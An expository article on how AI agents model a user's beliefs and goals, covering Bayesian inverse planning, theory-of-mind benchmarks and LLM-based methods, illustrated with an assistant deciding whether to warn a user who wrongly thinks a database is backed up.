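# How AI agents model a user's beliefs and goals, and use the model to learn and to explain

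## What it means for a machine to model its user's mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to someone else and to predict that person's behaviour from them. People use it to guess why a friend has gone quiet, or to work out what a colleague hasn't heard yet. An AI agent can do something similar by keeping a user model, which is an estimate of what the user believes, wants and knows. The agent revises this estimate as evidence comes in, and the estimate matters most when the user is mistaken about something.

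Suppose a user tells an AI assistant to delete an old database to free up storage, wrongly believing that the records are backed up. If the assistant carries out the command, it destroys records the user meant to keep. Asking "Are you sure?" hardly helps, because the user still believes there is a backup and will say yes. The assistant needs to tell the user that the database has no backup.

To pick out that fact, the assistant has to represent the actual situation (there is no backup), what the user believes about it (there is one) and what the user wants (to use less storage and keep the records intact). An assistant that didn't represent the belief would take the command as an informed decision to destroy the data. The assistant also needs to represent the goal to tell whether the missing backup is bad news, since a user with a legal duty to erase personal data would be glad to hear that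 no copy survives.

### Where the term comes from

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff's (1978) research on a chimpanzee. They wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because whoever infers them can use them to predict behaviour. To find out whether a chimpanzee makes such inferences, they showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, four short videotapes of an actor in a cage struggling to reach bananas. After each tape she chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose the solution in 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on one problem, where the actor had to take heavy cement blocks out of a box before moving it.

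Premack and Woodruff took this to mean that Sarah attributed to the actor both a purpose (he wants the bananas) and some knowledge (he knows how to get them). They acknowledged other explanations. Sarah might have recognised a familiar sequence of events and chosen the next step. Or she might have put herself in the actor's place and chosen what she would do there, which requires guessing what the actor wants but not what he knows. An assistant that reasoned this way could fail the database user. If it interprets the command as though the user knew everything the assistant knows, including that there is no backup, it will conclude that the user wants the records gone.

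Psychologists use the false-belief test to catch this mistake. Wimmer and Perner published the first version for children in 1983, and PsychTable's online entry *Theory of Mind* reprints their abstract. Children aged three to nine watched a character put an object in one place and leave. While the character was away, the object was moved, and the children had to say where the character would look for it. Younger children tend to name the object's actual location, while older ones name the place where the character left it. Most children make the switch during the preschool years. The test works because belief and fact lead to different answers. If the character had watched the move, a child with no notion of belief would also have answered correctly. Researchers now give language models written versions of the test.

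### Why a profile of habits is not enough

Much personalisation software keeps a profile of the user's preferences, traits and habits, inferred from past behaviour, but doesn't represent the user's beliefs. *Mind Modeling* (Gena, 2026) proposes that a system should instead keep explicit hypotheses about the user's beliefs, goals, emotions and knowledge, and revise them from one conversation to the next. In the paper's example, a robot helps an elderly person with a daily medication routine. If the person hesitates slightly at a check-in and doesn't mention the medication, a profile-based system might record this as poor adherence. Gena's robot considers three explanations: the person believes they have already taken the medicine, has forgotten or is unsure, or is avoiding the subject. It assigns a confidence to each and asks a tentative question. The right help depends on the explanation,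 since a reminder is useful to someone who forgot but would probably just annoy someone who is avoiding the subject.

A profile of the database user might record that this person clears out old files every few months and dislikes confirmation prompts. Both could be true, and together they would predict the command rather well. They would also be reasons to go ahead with the deletion.

Gena keeps the profile as a source of evidence. The paper offers a framework and one worked illustration but no experiment, and its distinction between a profile and a model of beliefs is a bit unclear, since statistical user models have long contained hidden variables. Gena answers that those variables exist to improve prediction in a particular task, while hypotheses about beliefs are there to explain what the person does. A more practical difference is that a belief, unlike a profile entry such as "dislikes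 prompts," has content that the agent can check against the facts and correct. If the user believes there is a backup and there isn't, the agent can tell them.

Which fact an explanation should mention depends on what the listener already knows. *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2020) describes three housemates who find the floor wet one morning after rain came through a hole in the roof. Bob knew about the hole but slept in a windowless room and missed the rain. Tom, just back from a trip, noticed the rain but had never heard about the hole. Mary, who knows both facts, explains the wet floor by telling Bob about the rain and Tom about the hole.

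In the notation of Shvo and colleagues, $B_i\varphi$ means that agent $i$ believes $\varphi$. The operator can be nested, so $B_{Mary}B_{Bob}\neg rain$ means that Mary believes Bob believes it did not rain. Mary's explanations depend on these nested beliefs, which may be wrong, and the assistant's explanations depend in the same way on its beliefs about what the user believes. Another user could type the same delete command knowing that there is no backup, but having mistaken the live database for a test copy. Telling that user that there is no backup would not correct the mistake.

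### What the user thinks the machine knows

A level-1 model covers the user's beliefs and goals but not the user's view of the agent. A level-2 model also covers what the user thinks the agent believes or will learn. The database user, for example, may well assume that the assistant checks for a backup before it deletes anything. In that case, if the assistant goes ahead without comment, it misleads the user by seeming to confirm that the backup exists.

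The extra level also changes how an agent should interpret what people do. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) presents a game in which robots propose moves and a user accepts or rejects them. A level-1 robot assumes that an accepted proposal serves the user's goals. A level-2 robot also takes into account that the user knows the robots are learning and so chooses feedback for its effect on them. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) had already built this reciprocity into a mathematical game in which the human acts partly to teach and the robot interprets the human's actions on that assumption.

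There is some evidence that a level-2 model helps with real people. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, analysed data from 30 participants who each taught card-sorting rules to three versions of a software learner. The level-2 version estimated what its teacher thought it had understood. When that estimate differed from what it had actually worked out, it named the part of the rule the teacher seemed to be trying to teach and an alternative it had not ruled out. After this two-part feedback, participants placed more informative cards for the level-2 version than for either comparison version. They also rated its feedback as more useful, with an average of 3.62 against 3.14 for each of the others. The comparison versions could also make two statements at a time, so the amount of feedback doesn't explain these results.

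They did not feel more confident, though, or finish significantly faster, and many wrote that the learners were indistinguishable or equally easy to teach. The study was small and the task was simple. Still, people seem to have taught the level-2 learner better without noticing.

The nesting can logically continue past two levels. Premack and Woodruff thought that about four embedded steps were enough to make people uncomfortable. Yuan and colleagues stop at level 2 because they consider that depth manageable for human users, and each further level requires more computation.

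To do all this, the agent must keep several representations separate. Akula, Liu and colleagues (2019) label three of them in *X-ToM*, a system that explains its image recognition to users through dialogue. Yuan and colleagues use the same labels for their robots.

| Estimate | Label | In the database situation |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's own state | M | No backup exists |
| The user's mind, as the machine infers it | UinM | The user believes in a backup, wants storage freed and wants the records kept |
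| The machine's mind, as the user infers it | MinU | The assistant has checked for a backup |

The agent can compare M with UinM to find what the user is missing about the world, and M with MinU to find where the user misunderstands the agent. Akula and colleagues use the second comparison to measure trust. They ask people to predict the system's output on new images, then check those predictions against the actual output.

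The table has no row for the user's actual state of mind, because the machine has no access to it. UinM can be badly wrong without any direct sign to the agent. Yuan and colleagues could measure the error only because they had assigned the participants their goals. MinU is also in the user's head, so the agent has to estimate it from what the user says and does.

### Estimating what nobody can observe

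*A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) defines the machine's task as learning a process that takes in an agent and returns a model of that agent. Given a situation, the model returns "insights" into what the agent intends, how it feels, and what it will probably do next. These outputs are uncertain because mental states are hidden, and Cuzzolin describes Bayesian methods as the mainstream way to handle that uncertainty.

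**Bayes' rule.** The agent lists candidate states of mind $m$, each a combination of beliefs and goals, and gives each one a probability. After the user takes an action $a$, it revises them:

$$P(m \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid m)\,P(m)}{\sum_{m'} P(a \mid m')\,P(m')}$$

$P(m)$ is the prior, the probability of that state of mind before the action. $P(a \mid m)$ is the likelihood, the probability of the action if the user were in that state. $P(m \mid a)$ is the posterior, the revised probability, and the sum in the denominator makes the posteriors add up to one. Researchers use the term "inverse planning" for working back from actions to beliefs and goals in this way.

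A user who gives the delete command is very unlikely to both know there is no backup and want to keep the records. The command is much weaker evidence for distinguishing a user who believes a backup exists from one who knows there is none and wants the data destroyed. If both would give the command with equal probability, the odds between them stay at their prior value, and the assistant needs other evidence to tell them apart.

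**Boltzmann rationality.** The likelihood has to come from some assumption about how people choose. A common one is that people pick better options more often, without always picking the best:

$$P(a \mid b, \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(a; b, \theta)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(a'; b, \theta)\big)}$$

Here $Q(a; b, \theta)$ is the value of action $a$ to a person with beliefs $b$ and goals $\theta$, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person chooses well. With $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random. When two options differ in value by one unit, the person picks the better one about 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and about 95% of the time with $\beta = 3$. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the person becomes perfectly rational. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) adopts this simplification for its level-2 human.

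The value in the formula is how good the user believes the outcome will be. Deleting the database scores well for someone who believes there is a backup, however bad the actual outcome, so a command that looks foolish can be good evidence of a false belief. The assumption's weakness is that it treats human errors as random and rarer when their consequences are worse, whereas people also make systematic errors. Callaghan and colleagues included two such tendencies, judging by resemblance and looking for whatever fits existing beliefs, in their learner's model of its teacher.

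**Decisions under partial observation.** An agent often has to act before it knows the state of the world. The standard mathematical model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent keeps a probability $b(s)$ for each possible state $s$. After taking action $a$ and receiving observation $o$, it updates them:

$$b'(s') \propto \Omega(o \mid s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

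$T$ gives the chance that the action turns state $s$ into state $s'$, and $\Omega$ gives the chance of the observation in that new state. The agent then looks for the action with the best expected result, counting later steps, across all the states it still considers possible.

The hidden state can include the user's mind. In the interactive version that Callaghan and colleagues use, each state pairs a fact about the task with a model of the other agent, which itself contains a simpler model. They use the framework only to track beliefs, because finding the best action with these nested models would take too much computation.

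In the database example, the hidden state includes whether a backup exists, whether the user thinks one exists, and what the user wants. The assistant can search the storage system to find out whether there is a backup, and it can ask the user questions to get evidence about the user's belief and goal. Neither step changes the database, so both are useful only for what the assistant learns before it decides whether to delete.

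## Inferring beliefs and goals from what the user does

Before the assistant deletes anything, it can use inverse planning to work out how much the command reveals about the user. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed the method as an account of how people understand each other, and an AI agent can follow the same steps:

1. List the hypotheses. Each one pairs a belief the user might hold with a goal the user might have, and each gets a prior probability.
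2. Predict behaviour under each hypothesis. A planner works out how good each available action would look to someone with that belief and that goal. Boltzmann rationality then turns those values into probabilities of choosing each action.
3. Weight the hypotheses. The agent applies Bayes' rule, so the hypotheses that best predicted what the user actually did gain probability.

The result, once the agent has rescaled it to sum to one, is a joint posterior over the belief $b$ and the goal $\theta$:

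$$P(b, \theta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b, \theta)\,P(b, \theta)$$

When the user acts again, the agent repeats the steps with this posterior as the new prior. To get the probability of a belief regardless of the goal, it sums the posterior over all goals.

### The delete command in numbers

Suppose the user could either delete the database or archive it to cheaper storage. Before seeing the command, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.8 to the user wanting to free space but keep the records, and 0.2 to the user wanting to be rid of them. It assigns 0.7 to the user knowing there is no backup, and 0.3 to the user wrongly thinking there is one. It treats the belief and the goal as independent, so each prior in the table is the probability of a goal multiplied by the probability of a belief. The values, invented for illustration, measure how good each action looks to a user with that belief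 and goal.

| Goal | Belief | Prior | Value of delete | Value of archive | Chance of "delete" | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the records | Mistaken | 0.24 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Keep the records | Informed | 0.56 | −3 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Be rid of them | Mistaken | 0.06 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Be rid of them | Informed | 0.14 | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.35 |

With the rationality parameter $\beta$ set to 1, the chance that the user in the first row asks for deletion is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or 0.73. Multiplying by the prior of 0.24 gives 0.175. The same products for all four rows add up to 0.353, so the first row's posterior probability is 0.175 divided by 0.353, or 0.50.

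The probability of a false belief, which is the sum of the two mistaken rows, rises from 0.30 to about 0.62. The probability that the user wants to keep the records is now about 0.53, and the probability that they want to be rid of them is about 0.47. An informed user who wants to keep the records was the most probable case at the start, but its probability is now close to zero.

So one command doubles the probability of a false belief and leaves the probability that the user wanted to keep the records close to one half. Assuming a more careful user barely changes this. With $\beta = 3$, the probability of a false belief is 0.67 and the probability of wanting to keep the records is 0.54, because the command is sensible under all the leading explanations. The prior matters much more. If the assistant had started out 95% sure that the user wanted to keep the records, both probabilities would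 be 0.84.

### Inferring only the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning is the case in which the agent infers only the reward, meaning how good each outcome is for the person. In its basic form it assumes that the person knows the true state of the world, $s$, so the belief drops out of the formula:

$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid s, \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

In the database example, this leaves only the two rows where the user is informed. Wanting the records gone scores 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.176, and wanting to keep them scores 0.8 × 0.018 = 0.014. The assistant would conclude with 92% confidence that the user wants the records gone, and it would delete them. The command, the values and the prior over goals haven't changed, so the error comes entirely from assuming that the user knows there is no backup.

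Engineers and cognitive scientists also tend to use these methods on different kinds of data. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, a review written for engineers, Ho and Griffiths (2021) observe that engineers often use large sets of expert behaviour to fit weights on a list of features. Cognitive scientists want to explain how people draw conclusions from a few observations and a lot of background knowledge, which is closer to the position of an assistant that has seen one command.

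### How closely the method matches human judgement

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested the goal-inference part of their account on animations of a dot moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and 16 participants rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a solid wall in the middle, and others had a wall with a gap. When the dot went around a wall with a gap, participants rated the goal that the gap led to as less likely. Inverse planning predicts this, since a dot heading for that goal would have taken the shortcut.

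The best version of the model allowed the dot's goal to change along the way, and its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.97. A rule that used only the latest move reached 0.96. The two differed mainly on a few trials where the latest move was ambiguous but the earlier path wasn't. In a second experiment, participants saw the whole path and then judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. The correlation was 0.95 for the model and 0.91 for the rule.

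The dot could see the whole maze, so these experiments involved no false beliefs. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) extended the approach to beliefs and desires together. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added what the person can see. In its main example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck nearby. He walks past it and around a building to a parking spot he couldn't see before, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers infer from his route that he wanted Mexican food and had wrongly expected the Mexican truck to be in the far spot, even though that truck never appears.

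For a single action, the model's posterior is:

$$P(b_0, b_1, \theta, p, s \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b_1, \theta)\,P(b_1 \mid p, b_0)\,P(p \mid s)\,P(b_0, \theta, s)$$

Read from right to left, the factors describe a student who starts with a belief $b_0$ and desires $\theta$ in a situation $s$, sees $p$, updates his belief to $b_1$ and acts. The leftmost factor is the Boltzmann planner from step 2. The middle two are new, and they let the observer reason forwards from what the student saw as well as backwards from what he did.

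Sixteen people rated the student's desires and his initial belief in 73 such scenarios. The model's predictions correlated with their ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. Baker and colleagues also tested a version that assumed the student knew where every truck was, the same assumption that misled the assistant above, and its correlations were 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. A rule of thumb based on the direction of movement did about as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77), but only after the researchers had fitted ten weights to the data, and it did worse on desires (0.62). In a second experiment, 176 people watched someone search for food and had to work out where three hidden food carts were. The full model's predictions correlated with their judgments at 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the rule of thumb.

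These figures measure agreement with human observers, not whether the observers were right, which couldn't be checked because the student was an animation with no real beliefs or goals. The researchers also fitted $\beta$ to the participants' ratings and left out five scenarios in which the student's behaviour made no rational sense. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate how rational others are. Most people plan a walk to lunch well, but they may not be as good at deciding what to do with an old database.

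### Networks that learn to predict agents

A Bayesian model needs a planner that suits the situation, and somebody usually has to write it. In 2018 Rabinowitz and colleagues tried to do without a planner by training a network, the Machine Theory of Mind network (ToMnet), on a large set of behaviour from artificial agents with different goals and perceptual abilities. As Ho and Griffiths describe it, the network began with no notion of rationality or mental states and learned to predict what each agent would do. It learned to summarise each agent in a short list of numbers, and it reproduced human-like inferences about goals, costs and perceptions. It handled false beliefs only to some extent, and Ho and Griffiths cite later work by Nematzadeh and colleagues that found standard networks have trouble representing them.

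Another problem for an assistant is that no number in such a list is labelled "believes there is a backup." Later researchers trained networks to output beliefs and desires explicitly. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, did this with simulated pedestrians who walk among 24 places and sometimes wrongly believe that a place is closed. The part of their network that predicts the destination receives only the estimated beliefs, the estimated preferences and the current path, so a researcher can change one belief and see how the prediction changes. Marking a place as closed in the estimated beliefs lowered the predicted probability that the pedestrian was going there.

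With half the path visible, the network picked the right destination 36% of the time, and a Bayesian inverse planner did so 35% of the time. With the full path visible, the network scored 56% and the planner 93%. The planner had an advantage because it assumed near-shortest routes, the kind the simulator produced.

The network estimated beliefs much less accurately than it predicted destinations. Its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 33% for places that pedestrians wrongly thought were closed. Doering and colleagues trained another version without a belief component, which predicted destinations about equally well. Predicting a user's actions well is therefore poor evidence that an agent has the user's beliefs right. The network also learned from the simulator's record of each pedestrian's beliefs, and no such record exists for real people.

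### When nobody can list the hypotheses

Four hypotheses were enough for the worked example. But a real user might also have confused the live database with a test copy, or be following a colleague's bad advice, and a designer can't list every such possibility in advance. Since 2025, several systems have used a language model to propose the hypotheses and then a Bayesian step to weight them.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, automate the whole procedure. A language model reads a description of events, decides which hidden variables matter and suggests a few possible values for each. The system drops the implausible ones. It then has the language model estimate the individual probabilities, such as how likely an action is given a belief and a goal, and it combines them with Bayes' rule. Finally it scores the model $M$ it has built for answering a question $q$ from observations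 $X$:

$$U(M, q) = -H\big(P(q \mid X)\big) - \alpha |M|$$

$H$ is the entropy of the answer, which is high when the answer is uncertain. $|M|$ is the number of hidden variables, and $\alpha$ is the penalty for each one. If the score is too low, the system adds a variable or looks further back in time.

In one test story, a florist sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them, and she starts arranging them into a bouquet. AutoToM's first model includes the state of the roses, what the florist observed and what she believes. These variables don't establish whether she saw the damage, so the model gives a probability of 0.50 that she thinks the roses are fresh. Its score is the negative sum of that answer's entropy (0.693) and a penalty for the variables (0.04). The result, −0.733, is below the threshold of −0.693, so AutoToM adds her action and her goal. A florist who wants a beautiful bouquet would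 be unlikely to use roses she knew were damaged, so her action suggests that she thinks they are fresh.

On five sets of test questions, AutoToM averaged 81% with GPT-4o as its language model, compared with 63% for GPT-4o alone. Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses and misjudges likelihoods when several hypotheses are similar. Another weakness is that its scoring rule favors confident answers whether or not they are correct, and in the database example the right answer is that the user's goal is uncertain.

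*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) presents thought tracing, a method for following a person's state of mind over time. It adapts sequential Monte Carlo, a standard way to track something hidden with a small set of weighted guesses. The guesses here are four hypotheses written in ordinary sentences, and a language model updates all four after each event. If the person has acted, the model also rates how likely the action would be under each hypothesis, on a six-option scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely." The program turns these ratings into weights. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, it resamples, copying the strong ones and dropping the weak ones. When the hypotheses become too alike, it has them paraphrased. Paraphrasing adds no new explanation, so a possibility the language model missed at the start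 may stay missing.

Thought tracing raised GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of reworded false-belief stories from 59.5% to 76%. Accuracy rose from 38.5% to 84.5% on the questions about false beliefs but fell from 80.5% to 67.5% on the questions about true beliefs. An assistant that misjudged true beliefs in this way would more often correct users who weren't mistaken.

Later systems divide the work differently. *LIRAS*, the method in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025), has a language model write a new agent model for each situation but keeps the Boltzmann assumption about actions. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot must infer what its human partner is trying to build. A language model predicts what the partner would do under each candidate target and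 compares these predictions with what the partner did, so the robot needs no separate planner for step 2.

Both AutoToM and thought tracing are slow because they call a language model many times for each inference. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a small model to produce the hypotheses $m_i$ and their probabilities $q_i$ in one pass. During training the model receives this reward:

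$$R = \sum_i q_i \log\big[P(a \mid m_i)\,P(m_i)\big] - \sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

For any given list of hypotheses, the reward is highest when the $q_i$ equal the Bayesian posterior over that list. Training therefore requires only a way to estimate the likelihoods and priors, not a record of what anyone really believed or wanted.

Twelve people then did simulated household tasks while a helper guessed their goals and fetched things. With MindZero they finished 19.7% faster than without help, compared with 2.6% for the same small model before training. With Gemini 3 Flash, a large commercial model, they finished 23.4% faster, which was not significantly different from MindZero. In an automated version of these tasks, MindZero's speedup was 19.1%, but it fell to 10.3% when the model could hold only one hypothesis at a time, which is fairly direct evidence that it helps to keep several hypotheses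 about the user.

In all these systems, the Bayesian step is only as accurate as the numbers that go into it. *Who Knows What* (2026) says in its survey of the field that the method is principled once someone has specified the variables, how they depend on each other and how strongly the evidence bears on them. Language models now supply many of the numbers, and those numbers can be wrong.

### Odd goals or poor reasoning

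Inverse planning also needs an assumption about how well people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot separate odd goals from poor reasoning. For example, the Boltzmann formula contains $\beta$ and the values $Q$ only as a product, so reversing the sign of both changes no prediction. A person who wants the records destroyed and chooses well behaves exactly like a person with the opposite values who reliably picks the worse option, so watching for longer won't distinguish the two.

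The same behaviour can often be explained as either a mistake or a change of goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum describe a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She might be behaving erratically, or she might have changed her mind or just finished an errand. They compared models of how people interpret movement through a maze, using a parameter $\beta$ that is lower when the model assumes more mistakes. The model with one fixed goal had to treat detours as mistakes, and it fitted people's ratings best with a $\beta$ of 0.5. The model with changeable goals fitted best at 2.0, because it could treat detours as sensible moves towards a different goal. The participants' ratings favoured the model with changeable goals, which shows how people explain detours but not whether their explanations are true.

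One way to choose between explanations that fit the same behaviour is to use a prior about what people tend to want and believe. Baker and colleagues accept that the problem has no unique solution without a strong prior. A prior can rule out the explanation that the user reliably picks the worse option, and it can also exclude goals that fit the behaviour only because they are so broad. Without a prior, MindZero could score well by guessing that the person wanted every object in the house, since almost any action serves that goal. Removing the prior reduced MindZero's speedup slightly, from 19.1% to 17.0%.

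Choosing the prior is difficult. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that a general preference for simple explanations isn't enough, so the agent needs substantive assumptions about people. Those assumptions can change what the agent infers, as the change from 0.8 to 0.95 did in the database example, and the agent may not be able to tell from the user's behaviour that they are wrong.

Another reply is to model human error in more detail. Ho and Griffiths describe resource rationality, the idea that people choose well given limited time and attention, which explains some biases as reasonable shortcuts. For instance, people who concentrate on extreme outcomes get steadier estimates from a few imagined cases, but those estimates are consistently biased. Researchers can study such errors where they have a good idea of the goal, as in choices between gambles for money. In a data set of more than 10,000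 pairs of gambles, a neural network predicted people's choices better than any existing psychological theory, and a mixture of the classic theories did equally well with much less data. Such models give the agent a better likelihood than treating errors as random noise. But the agent still has to assume that people who misjudge gambles make similar errors about backups, and Ho and Griffiths warn that models trained in one domain can do badly in another.

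An agent can also model a user without a planner. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) has a language model write short programs that describe a person's routines, then weights the programs by how well they predict what the person did. This method suits people who act from habit, but as with a profile of habits, the agent can't tell from such a program whether the user wants the records kept.

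The agent can also get evidence beyond the original action, either by asking a question or from a user who acts partly to teach it. In the database example, one answer about the user's goal could also tell the assistant a lot about the user's belief, because the two are correlated once the assistant has seen the command. The probability of a false belief rises from 0.62 to 0.95 if the assistant learns that the user wants to keep the records, and falls to 0.26 if it learns that the user wants them gone.

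## Getting a language model to track the user's state of mind, and testing whether it helps

Most AI assistants are language models, and a language model can guess what a user believes without an explicit list of weighted hypotheses. One reason it guesses badly is that it reads everything in its context at once. If the database assistant has read a log entry showing that someone switched off the nightly backup, it may answer as though the user had read the entry too. In *UserHarness*, Qian, Liu and Ji (2026) call this error "perspective leakage", meaning that the model answers from the true state of the world when asked what someone believes. Researchers have tried to prevent it with prompts, programs that track who saw what, and further training.

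### Prompts

In 2024 Wilf and colleagues proposed a two-step prompt for perspective-taking. The model first cuts a story down to the events a given character saw or heard about. It then answers questions about that character from the shortened version alone. In a false-belief story, where an object is moved while the character is out of the room, the shortened version omits the move and gives only the old location.

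The foresee-and-reflect prompt, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead has the model describe how events might continue and use those descriptions to choose a response. In the database example, the model might describe a colleague asking for an old record next month and the user looking for the backup. It would then have a reason to mention the missing backup, even if it never described the user's belief.

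Both prompts need changes before they work in a conversation, which has no finished story to shorten or continue. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewrote them in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* Their perspective-taking prompt has the model consider how much the user knows, what the user wants and may be assuming, and what information is missing, and then fit the answer to that. Their foresee-and-reflect prompt has the model infer the user's underlying goal and anticipate follow-up questions. The original perspective-taking prompt worked by hiding information from the model, but the new one no longer does this.

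### Rebuilding the user's beliefs step by step

Qian and colleagues move the bookkeeping out of the model's free-form reasoning and into a fixed procedure. UserHarness goes through a story one event at a time. For each person $u$ at time $t$, it works out which part of the situation the person could observe ($O_t^u$), what the person then believes ($B_t^u$) and what the person does as a result. The action may change the situation, and the cycle starts again with the next event. Each new belief comes from the previous belief and the new observation, under a set of rules $\mathcal{R}$:

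$$B_t^u = \Gamma_{\mathcal{R}}(B_{t-1}^u, O_t^u)$$

Under these rules, an event changes the beliefs only of people who observe it, and a message changes the beliefs only of people who receive it. People who watch an event together can each believe that the others saw it. People act on what they believe and want, even when the belief is wrong. The language model translates the story into these terms and checks the finished record, and the procedure picks the answer that is consistent with that record.

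Suppose an administrator switched off the backups in March and emailed a team that the user isn't on. The user's old belief that the data is backed up stays in the record.

On five sets of story questions, GPT-5.4's average accuracy rose from 73% with direct questions to 96% with UserHarness. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model that Meta released in 2024, rose from 51% to 92%. Most of the remaining errors involved deeply nested beliefs, predictions of future actions or social goals.

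Qian and colleagues then removed the language model and ran the rules alone. The rules scored 100% on the ToMi set and between 86% and 94% on three others, but only 7% on the fifth. The researchers had refined the rules using the test stories, though not the answers, so the rules may depend on quirks of those stories. Still, a fixed program answered every ToMi question correctly, so a perfect score on ToMi is weak evidence that a model can track a real user's state of mind.

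UserHarness also requires information about who observed what. A story provides this, but an assistant may only be able to tell that an email was sent, not whether the user read it. The procedure must then attribute one belief to the user, whereas the weighted hypotheses in the previous section would keep both possibilities open.

### Training on theory-of-mind questions

Training, unlike prompts and scaffolds, changes the model itself. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained models on theory-of-mind questions. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce correct answers, with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out its reasoning, gives an answer and receives a reward. The reinforcement learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the rewards for eight responses to each question and makes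 the better responses more likely.

The basic reward is one point for the right format and one for the right answer. About half of the trained model's genuine mistakes came from tracking the wrong person or object, so Zhong and colleagues also tried a reward for getting the roles right. In the question "What does Mary think Bob knows?", Mary is the person whose mind the question is about, and Bob is the target of her thought. A nested question has one such pair at each level $k$. The model has to name both people, $\hat a_k$ and $\hat t_k$, at every level, and it earns the extra point only if all the names match the correct ones, $a_k^\star$ and $t_k^\star$:

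$$R_{\text{tom}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat a_k = a_k^\star \text{ and } \hat t_k = t_k^\star \text{ for every } k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A level-2 model of the user depends on this distinction. An assistant that mixed up the roles might work out whether the user has checked for a backup when it needed to know whether the user thinks the assistant has checked.

The role reward helped a little. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, started at 46.4% on OpenToM, a set of stories. Supervised fine-tuning brought it to 83.1%, reinforcement learning with the basic reward to 89.1%, and the role reward to 90.6%. On ToMATO, a set of questions about conversations, the role reward raised accuracy from 90.0% to 91.9%. Written reasoning mattered more, since without it reinforcement learning reached only 78.7% on OpenToM.

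The choice of training questions mattered too. Zhong and colleagues had a language model suggest crude rules for guessing the answers in eight popular sets of questions, and ran each rule as a small program. They also checked whether surface features, such as an answer's length, revealed the correct answer. Four of the eight sets had shortcuts. In Hi-ToM, which asks about nested beliefs, a program can get 95% of the answers right by ignoring most of the nesting and giving the object's location when the outermost person in the question leaves.

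Training on such questions can make a model worse on other tests. Training on ExploreToM, another of the four flawed sets, raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on that set from 62% to about 95% but lowered its accuracy on Hi-ToM from 44% to about 35%. By contrast, reinforcement learning on OpenToM, where the audit found no shortcuts, raised accuracy on OpenToM by more than 40 points. Some of the improvement transferred to ToMATO, where accuracy rose from 67.5% to 70.4%.

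### Stating a belief and acting on it

These results all come from story tests, in which a model reads about some events and answers questions about them, such as whether a character thinks there is a backup. An assistant that can answer that question may still fail to warn the database user. In an applied test, the model has to use the character's belief, for example to predict what the character will do or to decide whether to speak up. In an interactive test, the model talks with a real or simulated person, and researchers measure how the conversation turns out.

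*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) measured the difference between the story and applied tests with SimpleToM, a set of 1,147 very short stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can and walks to the cashier. The model is asked whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report the mould, and whether it is reasonable if she pays. Each question has two options, so guessing would score about 50%.

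| Model | Recognises what the person knows | Predicts what the person does | Judges whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 28.9% | 26.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.4% | 50.7% | 74.0% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 100.0% | 69.6% | 3.1% |

Llama almost always identified the person as unaware of the problem, but usually predicted that they would act as if they knew about it. GPT-oss-20B predicted behaviour better, but nearly always judged people by facts they didn't know.

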